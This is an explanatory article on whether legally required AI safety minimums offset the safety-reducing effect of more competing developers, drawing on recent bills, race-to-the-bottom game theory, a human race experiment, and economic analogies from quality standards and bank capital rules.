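# Mandatory safety floors and the effect of more competitors on AI safety

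## Safety floors and the claim that they offset competition

A safety floor is a minimum level of safety that the law requires of every developer it covers, regardless of what rivals do. Aircraft makers and drug companies have long worked under such rules, and since 2025 California, New York and Illinois have passed early versions for artificial intelligence. One argument for going further is that if every company must do the same safety work, none can get ahead by skipping it, so one more competitor should do little harm.

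If the argument is right, governments do not have to choose between a safe industry and one with many competitors. That would be useful, because competition also has benefits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. The worry is that companies will drop safety measures as they compete.

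### How racing works

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explained why such companies might cut safety work. Testing a model, studying how people might misuse it and holding back a release all take money and time. If coming first is worth more to a company than coming second, and second more than third, the company has a reason to trim this work. Doing so moves it up in the expected order of finish and pushes the others down, which gives them a reason to trim as well. The racing effect is the fall in each developer's safety effort, or the rise in its speed, that comes from adding competitors. Askell and colleagues assumed at least a moderate advantage to being first, but granted that AI might not offer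 one.

A race of this sort can settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no party can do better by changing only its own choice. For example, two bakeries on the same street each earn 100 a week if both close on Sundays. If only one opens, it earns 120 and the other earns 80. If both open, they spread the same customers over seven days, pay more wages and earn 90 each. Each bakery earns more by opening whatever the other does (120 against 100, or 90 against 80), so both open, and neither can improve on 90 by closing alone. A law that shuts every bakery on Sundays brings them back to 100 each. A third bakery would take some of their trade, but it could not bring Sunday opening back. The law covers only Sundays, though, so the bakeries may start competing over who opens earliest on other days.

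### What a law can require

AI laws and bills set different kinds of safety floor. A disclosure floor requires developers to publish safety plans and test results, or to report incidents, but sets no required level of safety. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. A testing floor requires developers to carry out set tests or audits but does not prescribe a result. OpenAI's 2026 proposal for outside evaluation would amount to a testing floor if Congress enacted it, since the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator cannot block a deployment.

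A release standard requires a product to reach a level of safety before a company may sell or use it, and lets an authority block a product that falls short. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill of late 2026, would set up something close to this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model. A security requirement guards against theft, mostly of a model's weights. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic has proposed requiring companies to protect weights from both outsiders and their own staff, and to run regular trial break-ins.

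All of these differ from a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise by a company that no law enforces as such. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company evaluates and reduces risks as its models improve, began as a voluntary commitment.

The simple argument that a safety floor offsets competition fits a release standard best, because only a standard that requires a particular result sets a level of safety that no competitor can go below. A testing floor guarantees that models are tested, but not that they meet any such level. A developer can satisfy a disclosure floor by truthfully reporting that it did very little. Publicity may still shame the developer into doing more, or drive customers away, but Askell and colleagues doubted that customers could judge the safety of a complex model even with the information in hand.

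### Three meanings of the claim

The claim that "the number of firms matters less" can refer to safety per developer, the speed of development or total risk. A floor may help with one without affecting the others.

Safety per developer is the care that each company takes with its own models. A floor affects it directly, because a company must meet the legal standard whether it has two rivals or nine.

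Two companies can pass identical tests and still race to build the next model, so a minimum of safety work differs from a speed rule, which is a common limit on how fast developers advance capabilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a version that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026. It would use pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw language model compresses text, along with other measurements. Each lab would voluntarily promise not to cross a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman made a similar call later that month, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

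Total risk, the chance that at least one developer causes a disaster, can rise even if every developer behaves as safely as before. Suppose a safety floor holds each developer's chance of causing a disaster at 1 percent, and these chances are independent. Total risk is then about 3 percent with three developers and about 9.6 percent with ten. In this example, the floor completely removes the effect of racing on each developer's safety, but adding developers still raises total risk considerably.

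### Where the claim comes from

Much of the case rests on a comparison with other industries. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their answer was that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces together raise the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers accept. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats this explanation and adds that AI lacks most of these forces. The comparison is suggestive, but legal minimums are only one of the four forces, so it does not show how much they would achieve alone. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) puts more weight on the law, arguing that some companies will cut corners even when others regulate themselves.

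Companies and legislators have since taken up the argument. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it warned that without the law, labs might face growing incentives to scale back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. With the law, they would have "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional." The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, used the same metaphor and presented the bill as turning existing voluntary commitments into law. A level playing field concerns the terms on which companies compete, so the claim that it makes the number of competitors matter less needs a separate argument.

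In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for much more than disclosure. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* defends transparency laws as the right choice for 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take and a detailed statute might have missed the important ones. Amodei now considers these laws insufficient. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities, he writes, showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. He compares such models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

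The proposal would require a qualified third party to test any model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, subject to protections against political favouritism. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to meet strong security standards and report serious incidents promptly.

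Anthropic (2026) gave more detail in an Advanced AI Framework released with the essay. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and give an outside evaluator access to their most capable models. The framework is more tentative than the essay about blocking. It offers policymakers a range of options, including one in which the agency must sue to obtain a remedy, and allows them to start with a lighter version. The trigger is a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards. The framework puts no figure on acceptable risk, so whoever interprets that phrase decides how strict the floor is.

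In June, Amodei based his case on how dangerous the models had become, and he did not argue that a floor would make the number of developers less important. He came closer to that argument in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, assumes a sizable number of actors able to build powerful AI, and argues that the risk depends heavily on how they build it, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back. But the essay's principles for legislation go beyond a minimum of safety work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five, including evaluators who work inside the companies and a speed limit.

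Anthropic circulated a less demanding draft bill in Congress between the two essays. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would rewrite part of it.

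Many groups outside the industry want the government to set the standard. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations argued that transparency is not enough without binding federal standards, and that companies should not write those standards. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the proposed SAFE AI Act, called her plan "a floor – not a ceiling" in a press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), meaning that states could adopt stronger rules than the federal ones. American debates often use "floor" in this sense.

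### Doubts and conditions

Safety floors may be too low to change anything. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the more modest state bills, which mirror industry practice, became law while the most demanding ones failed to gain traction. Floors may also lack enforcement. SB 53's maximum penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Floors may protect incumbents, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's June proposal would draw this accusation. Floors may also slow one country while its rivals face no such limits. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces this argument through American politics and disputes it.

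For the claim to hold, then, a good deal has to be true of the floor.

1. It must bind. A binding floor sits above the safety level a developer would have chosen without it. Imagine a company that would devote 10 percent of its effort to safety with two rivals and 6 percent with five. A floor of 8 percent changes nothing in the smaller field and holds the company up in the larger one. A law that only writes down current practice, as Anthropic said SB 53 would for many companies, could therefore start to matter later, once competition pulled practice down. It would not prevent the slide from 10 to 8.

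2. It must cover every serious rival. Anthropic warned in 2025 that SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models, and its own later proposal starts at a tenth of that. Gaps can also open between a developer and the companies that adapt its models for particular uses. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled the two together and found that weak rules on the adapters alone can backfire. Suitable standards on both raised safety and performance above what either side reached without regulation, because each could count on the other's effort.

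3. Somebody must enforce it, and competition can creep back in at this point. The 2026 framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers seek out the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the October draft let evaluators certify themselves, which would push them to compete on price and on how little they bothered their clients. Delegated certification, an arrangement in which a regulator lets the regulated company's own staff approve parts of its product, raises a similar problem.

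4. It must keep up with the technology. Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, because he feared that its precise tests would quickly go out of date, as he explained in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The opposite fault is a law that nobody can update. Hashim criticised the October draft because it never allowed the Commerce Department to define a safe model. Delay does damage too: most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months.

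5. It must govern what the companies compete on. Askell and colleagues observed that companies can stop competing on safety and go on competing in research and development. For them this was a reassurance, since cooperation on safety need not end useful rivalry. It is less reassuring if the danger lies in the pace of research itself. The SAFE AI Act would address that with a speed rule, by letting a federal body make developers specify limits on the growth of capabilities, or on the inputs to development, and keep to them.

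## Why more competitors can mean less safety

A safety floor has something to offset only if extra developers reduce someone's safety effort. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models to work out when this happens. Most of these models imply that more competitors bring more danger, but some imply the reverse. The result depends on who gets hurt when a developer cuts corners and how much the developer gains by it.

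### A race with one winner

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. This race has often been the starting point for later models.

1. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ. Every value in that range is equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
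3. The team with the highest value of c − s builds its AI first, and the race ends.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team scores 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team scores 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

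The value of µ determines how much a team can gain by skimping on safety. At µ = 1, dropping all precautions gives a team an advantage at least as large as the skill gap between the best and worst possible teams, so recklessness can make up for almost any lack of skill. At µ = 5, skill usually decides the race.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it, so the gain is εse/µ. On the other side, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI would now be more dangerous by ε. That costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

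s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

Cutting safety improves a team's chances of winning by the same amount whether it has one rival or nine, but with nine rivals the team bears the consequences of its own cut only one time in ten. With µ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 80 percent with five and 90 percent with ten. Halving the enmity reduces these figures to 0, 60 and 80 percent. The model offers no way to measure µ or e in a real industry, so these percentages show how the risk changes but don't estimate its actual size.

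Only one team builds an AI here, so the increase comes entirely from the racing effect. It does not include the extra danger of several companies each releasing a model that could cause a disaster.

### What the teams know about each other

Now suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities. The strongest team always wins, and it only has to worry about the runner-up. Armstrong and colleagues showed that the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. At any higher level, the runner-up could gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. Adding teams tends to shrink the lead. At µ = 1, the lead averages 1/3 with two teams and 1/11 with ten.

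More teams can reduce the risk in some cases where each team knows only its own capability. A strong team then has little reason to cut safety, because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team has to cut safety to have a chance. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. As the number of teams, n, grows, a team of any given capability takes less care. But the most capable team still wins, and the best of five teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two. If µ is large enough, the winner's greater capability can raise its safety level by more than the added competition lowers it.

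The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | Its own capability | 3% | 1% | 17% |
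| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | Everyone's capability | 10% | 22% | 38% |

The fifth row contains an exception, where risk falls as the number of teams goes from two to five, but it rises again at ten. With two teams, any team whose capability reaches 1.5 takes full precautions, so the winner is risky only if both fall short of that. With five teams the threshold rises to 3, but the winner is risky only if all five fall short. With ten the threshold is 5.5, which no team can reach when µ is 5, so any winner skips some precautions. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and they recommended encouraging groups to merge.

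Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race was safest when no team knew its own capability or its rivals', which would make information about rivals a source of risk. It is less settled whether public information, where every team knows every team's capability, is safer than private information, where each knows only its own. Emery-Xu's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* finds public information less risky unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance nearly determines who wins. Armstrong and colleagues found it safer only when capability mattered little and enmity was low. These findings are somewhat relevant to disclosure floors, although those laws mostly reveal what developers do about safety, not how far ahead they are.

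### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

Teams in that model can gain speed only by giving up safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm a limited budget of resources to divide between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Putting more resources into speed improves a firm's chance of getting there first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays arrival.

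If the industry's total resources are fixed and split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. The industry therefore spends more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms still race to do it. In a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's policy school, Dziuda explained that a firm may as well try to win because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it had taken part in the race.

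Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI carries a 20 percent risk of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, whoever built it. Success is worth 20 to the winner and nothing to the others. Building AGI is worth −4 on average (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100), but watching a rival build it is worth −20. A firm that expects somebody to build AGI will therefore try to build it first, although every firm would be better off if nobody did. Tan's *The Suicide Region* offers a similar explanation of why the United States and China are accelerating AI investment while acknowledging that it could lead to a global catastrophe.

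The critical size also complicates the case for limiting computing power. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical size. When there are few firms, they may use some of the extra resources to make their systems safer, so limiting computing power could increase that risk. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggested that governments might reduce the number of competitors and give more support to those that remain.

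A firm in this model can also slow its rivals by convincingly committing to more safety and less speed, because they then have less to fear from caution. Bueno de Mesquita concluded that companies may have selfish reasons to ask for industry-wide rules, since common constraints relieve the pressure to give up safety.

### How people behave in a race

These models describe firms that calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. Participants recruited online were paired, and each played a company in a race for technological supremacy.

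In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe development also earned more immediately, since two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the players chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further when it ended won 100 points, worth £2.

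The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round on. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a person's general appetite for risk to predict unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, players chose it 64 percent of the time. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation.

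The finding in the paper's title comes from unplanned analyses. The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rival's last move. In the fullest version of the analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe and was about level in the race had roughly 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

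The experiment gives fair evidence that people match a rival's recklessness, but only a hint that falling behind makes them reckless. The researchers warn against treating either pattern as causal. If people do copy the least careful rival they can see, adding rivals would make it more likely that one acts recklessly and others follow. The experiment did not test this, because every race had exactly two players.

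### When extra rivals make developers more careful

Polborn, one of the three economists behind the fixed-pool model, had reached almost the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper's model, each player decides how loosely to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make a player's version stronger, which improves the player's chance of winning the competition. But if any player crosses a danger threshold, which nobody can locate in advance, all of them suffer the catastrophe.

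The players end up with equally loose restrictions. Anyone more careful than the loosest player would give up strength without making the world safer, because the loosest player alone determines the risk. A player considering even looser restrictions has to weigh a better chance of winning against a greater chance of catastrophe. The more players there are, the less a small gain in strength improves a player's chance of winning. The improvement is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players, and this factor falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten. Polborn therefore found that two competitors are the worst case, less safe than either one developer or five.

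Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that two is the most dangerous number of competitors only if the player that most wants to win values winning no more than it fears the catastrophe. If it values winning more than that, a third competitor adds to the danger. The result also describes the most careful outcome that the players can sustain. Complete recklessness is always possible too, however many players there are, because a player gains nothing by holding back once the others have dropped all restraint.

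Armstrong and colleagues reached a different answer from Polborn because they made different assumptions about when a team suffers from its own carelessness. In their race, this happens only if the team wins. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so the expected harm to a team from its own carelessness falls while the benefit stays the same. In Polborn's model, players suffer from their own carelessness whether they win or lose, so adding players hardly changes the expected harm but reduces the benefit.

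### When accidents cost the firm money

Competition may also support safety if unsafe products are bad for business. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied a case in which one company supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run customer chatbots. If a chatbot gives someone unqualified legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers or it is fined. Both the agencies and the supplier can spend money to make the model safer, and the supplier can charge the agencies higher fees for a safer model.

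Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. This raises its own profit but not the industry's combined profit.

Tsoy found that each agency spends less on safety as the number of agencies grows, because competition lowers its sales and profits. The supplier tends to spend more, since one improvement to the model serves all its customers. Adding an agency can therefore reduce the total safety investment behind each chatbot when there are few agencies, and increase it when there are many.

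For frontier AI, the number of suppliers matters more, and Tsoy's main model has only one. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks and covers smaller failures that further training can reduce. It gives much more reason to expect competing companies to fix faults that their customers notice and dislike than to prevent a disaster that has never happened and whose victims may not be customers.

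### Releasing too early or too late

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms release a model instead of how much they spend on it. Each of two firms can release now, or test for one period and then decide. A release reveals whether the model is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe model after one period of harm. The firm pays for only part of that harm. If one firm releases early and its model is safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market when the other enters.

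With perfect tests, the two firms earn the most together by waiting whenever an untested release would lose money on average. But competition can still push both to release untested models. Suppose each model has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, the two models' risks have a correlation of 0.5, and the firms value both periods equally. A safe model earns a firm 1 per period if it has the whole market, and an unsafe one costs the firm 4.5. A firm that alone releases an untested model therefore loses 0.1 on average in the first period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5).

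A firm that releases early alone loses 0.1, but if both release early, they split the market and each loses only 0.05. If an early firm keeps 75 percent of the market, its head start is worth 0.18 in the second period. That exceeds either loss, so both firms release early whatever they expect of each other. If it keeps 60 percent, the head start is worth 0.072, so each firm releases early if it expects the other to and waits otherwise. If it keeps 55 percent, the head start is worth 0.036, which is less than either loss, so both wait.

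Two firms can also wait too long to release their models when tests are poor and the models are very similar. Each firm can then learn whether its own model is safe from the other's release, so each would like the other to go first. Both may hold back even though they would earn more in total by releasing together. Choi and colleagues found that as models become more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long, and then to waiting when that is the right choice for both.

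"Too long" here means longer than would maximize the firms' joint profit. Choi and colleagues found that when the possible harm to society is large, society usually does best if neither firm releases early, so the delay would do no damage. They compared two competing firms with two coordinating ones, so their results provide little evidence about whether ten firms would behave worse than two.

### Which assumptions fit frontier AI

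The effect of extra competitors depends largely on how long a lead lasts. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a lasting lead in AI. A popular model attracts users whose data can improve it, a strong in-house model speeds up work on the next one, and customers find it hard to leave a system that has learned their habits. They also cite research suggesting that the data advantage may be weaker where learning soon levels off. If a lead becomes permanent, the industry will look more like the race with one winner, and extra competitors will usually make it more dangerous. If several companies go on selling rival models, the industry will look more like Polborn's set-up.

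But Polborn's reassuring result requires two conditions besides a shared market. Developers must treat any catastrophe as their own loss, even if a competitor's model causes it. They must also face the same danger threshold, so that ten equally careful developers are no more dangerous than two. If their models can fail independently, adding competitors can make the industry riskier even when each company becomes more careful. For example, ten developers that each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster create more than twice the total risk of two that each have a 2 percent chance.

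## What an enforced minimum does to the race

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team can cut its safety to zero. Suppose instead that the law forbids any safety level below σ and that every team obeys. Armstrong and colleagues did not study this case, so the results below are derived here from their assumptions.

### The race model with a floor

When no team knows how capable anyone is, the teams in the original model settle on a safety level of µ/(en). Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and µ measures how much skill counts compared with recklessness. With a floor, each team chooses

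s = the larger of σ and µ/(en),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. While µ/(en) is above σ, the floor has no effect and each new rival lowers safety as before. Once n exceeds µ/(eσ), every team would like to cut further but cannot, so additional rivals change nothing.

With µ and e both at 1 and a safety floor of 0.5, two teams are enough to push safety down to the floor. The risk of disaster is then 50 percent, and it stays there with five teams or ten. This result depends on the starting point. If enmity (e) is half as great, two teams take full precautions without any law. A third team raises the risk to 33 percent and a fourth raises it to 50 percent, where the floor prevents any further increase.

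The result changes when every team knows every other team's capability. With e at 1 and no floor, the leader's safety equals its lead, because the runner-up would drop all its precautions to overtake. With a floor, the runner-up cannot go below σ, so the leader can set its safety at σ plus its lead, up to 1, without being overtaken. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses 0.3 without a floor and 0.8 with a floor of 0.5.

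Leads shrink as teams join. Averaging over all the possible leads, with µ and e at 1, gives a risk of

(1 − σ) − (1 − σⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1).

The table compares the risks with and without a floor of 0.5, again with µ and e at 1.

| What each team knows | Floor | Two teams | Five teams | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Its own capability | None | 67% | 83% | 91% |
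| Its own capability | 0.5 | 46% | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | None | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.5 | 21% | 34% | 41% |

If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team stays at the floor and a strong one may go above it. With two teams, the most capable team possible chooses a safety level of 0.625, compared with 0.5 without the floor. With three or more teams, competition keeps every team at the floor.

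The floor reduces risk most when capabilities are public, but this is also where the number of teams still matters. Going from two teams to ten adds about 20 percentage points of risk with the floor and 24 without it, because competition reduces the leader's margin above the minimum almost as fast as it reduces the leader's safety without the floor.

A floor of σ caps the risk at 1 − σ, so the height of the floor matters much more than the number of teams. With a floor of 0.9, the risk is about 1 percent with two teams and 4 percent with ten.

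Even a low floor helps when capabilities are public. A leader that is 0.3 ahead in capability already chooses a safety level of 0.3, well above a floor of 0.1. But with the floor in place, the leader raises its safety level to 0.4, because the runner-up can no longer threaten to drop to zero. The risk falls by about 10 percentage points, to 57 percent with two teams, 73 percent with five and 81 percent with ten. This depends on the leader being sure that its rivals will comply, and one strong rival outside the law would bring the threat back.

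### Why firms above the minimum may improve

Economists had already found that a minimum standard can lead even firms that already exceed it to improve, though for a different reason. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) studied firms that compete on price and choose the quality of their product, where higher quality costs more to develop. Without a minimum standard, one firm makes a good, expensive product and another makes a poor, cheap one, because similar products would start a price war.

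A minimum standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve, which makes the products more alike and price competition more intense. The higher-quality firm already meets the standard, but it also raises its quality to restore some of the difference.

In a standard two-firm version of this model, buyers differ in how much they will pay for quality, and the cost of developing a product rises with the square of its quality. Without regulation, the firms choose qualities of 253 and 48 on an arbitrary scale. A legal minimum of 80 raises the weaker firm's quality by 32 points and the better firm's by about 7, to 260. The better product becomes about 10 percent cheaper. Profits fall by 22 percent at the better firm and by 44 percent at the weaker one.

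*Minimum quality standard regulation* describes the same pattern in Ronnen's model, where the better firm improves by less than the weaker one, so the gap narrows and prices fall. It also points out that papers in this field assume perfect compliance.

The standard has to be moderate. In the example, a minimum above about 96 would make the weaker firm lose money and leave the market. With no rival to differentiate its quality from, the remaining firm would choose a quality of 250, slightly below its original level.

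Ronnen concluded that a well-chosen standard makes society better off, and that the case is stronger when high quality also benefits people who do not buy the product, as with safety products. Later work showed that this depends on the form of competition. In *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, Valletti (2000) assumed that firms compete over how much to sell instead of what price to charge, and found that a mildly restrictive standard then always reduces total welfare.

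Pezzino, an economist at the University of Manchester, extended the analysis to three identical firms that compete on quantity. In this model, a standard raises average quality but lowers welfare if all the firms are domestic. Pezzino contrasts the rise in quality with earlier findings for more than two firms that compete on price. Ronnen's result for price competition may therefore be least reliable when the number of firms grows, which is the case that matters here.

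*Regulating quality by regulating quantity* argues against minimum standards altogether. It finds that when a new firm enters a market against an established one, a regulator does better to limit the established firm's output or capacity. This shields the new firm from price competition, which makes investing in quality profitable.

Welfare in these models depends mostly on prices, profits and what buyers get for their money. A standard can therefore lower welfare and still make products safer, as Pezzino's result for average quality suggests. The findings of Valletti and Pezzino are better evidence that a floor could lower welfare in this sense than that it would fail to protect people.

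A more serious obstacle to applying Ronnen's result to frontier AI is that the better firm improves because customers will pay for the difference. As in Tsoy's model, that gives it little reason to guard against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

### How capital rules can restore prudence

Banks offer a closer parallel to a race, because competition can give them a reason to gamble. Repullo (2002), in *Capital Requirements, Market Power, and Risk-Taking in Banking*, modelled banks that compete for deposits and then choose between a prudent investment and a gamble that is worse on average but pays more if it succeeds. A bank's franchise value, the future profits it would lose by failing, discourages it from gambling. Strong competition reduces those profits, and once they are small enough, every bank gambles.

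In a hypothetical example, a bank invests 100 of its depositors' money. It can choose a prudent asset that returns 106 for certain, or a gamble that returns 110 with a probability of 80 percent and 50 otherwise, for an average of 98. When there is little competition, the bank pays depositors 2 percent interest and earns 4 a year from the prudent asset. Gambling would earn it 6.4 on average, because somebody else bears most of the loss when the gamble fails. But the bank would also lose its future profits if the gamble failed, and these are worth 40 if it discounts them at 10 percent a year. A 20 percent chance of losing 40 is an expected loss of 8, which is more than the extra 2.4 from gambling, so the bank stays prudent.

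If competition pushes the deposit rate up to 5 percent, the bank earns only 1 a year, and its future profits are worth 10. Gambling adds 3 to its expected earnings this year and costs it 2 in expected future profits, so it gambles.

A capital requirement makes the owners supply part of the money themselves. Say they must put in 10 of the 100, and that this 10 could have earned 10 percent elsewhere. If the deposit rate falls to about 4.4 percent, the bank still makes 1 a year after subtracting that forgone return. Gambling now adds only 0.8, because the owners lose their own 10 when the gamble fails, while the expected loss of future profits is still 2. The bank becomes prudent again, although it faces as much competition as before.

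The fall in the deposit rate matters to the argument. In Repullo's model, capital requirements leave franchise values intact, and depositors bear the cost through lower interest. If the bank in the example bore the cost itself, it would make 0.5 a year and its future profits would be worth only 5. Gambling would then add 0.9 and cost 1 in expected future profits, so the rule would barely deter it.

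This opposing effect, in which a costly rule leaves a bank with less to lose, was known before Repullo's paper. In the lecture slides *Competition in Banking*, Martinez-Miera (2025) traces it to work by Blum in 1999. If the effect is strong enough, a capital requirement can encourage the gambling it is meant to prevent. Martinez-Miera also notes that at intermediate profit margins Repullo's model has both a prudent and a gambling equilibrium, so banks in the same market conditions could end up in either.

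In another version of the paper, Repullo found that regulators could avoid the cost to depositors by requiring more capital for riskier investments. Prudent banks then face a lower requirement, while the higher requirement for risky investments discourages gambling. The equivalent for AI would be a safety floor that rises with the danger of the model instead of staying the same for all of a developer's models.

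Even a rule that works may need to change with the number of firms. In a related model, Chiesa (2000), in *Incentive-Based Lending Capacity, Competition and Regulation in Banking*, found that the best capital requirement for society is higher when the banking sector is more fragmented. On this view, a regulator can offset extra competition only by raising the floor as competitors arrive, so a fixed standard set by statute would gradually become too weak.

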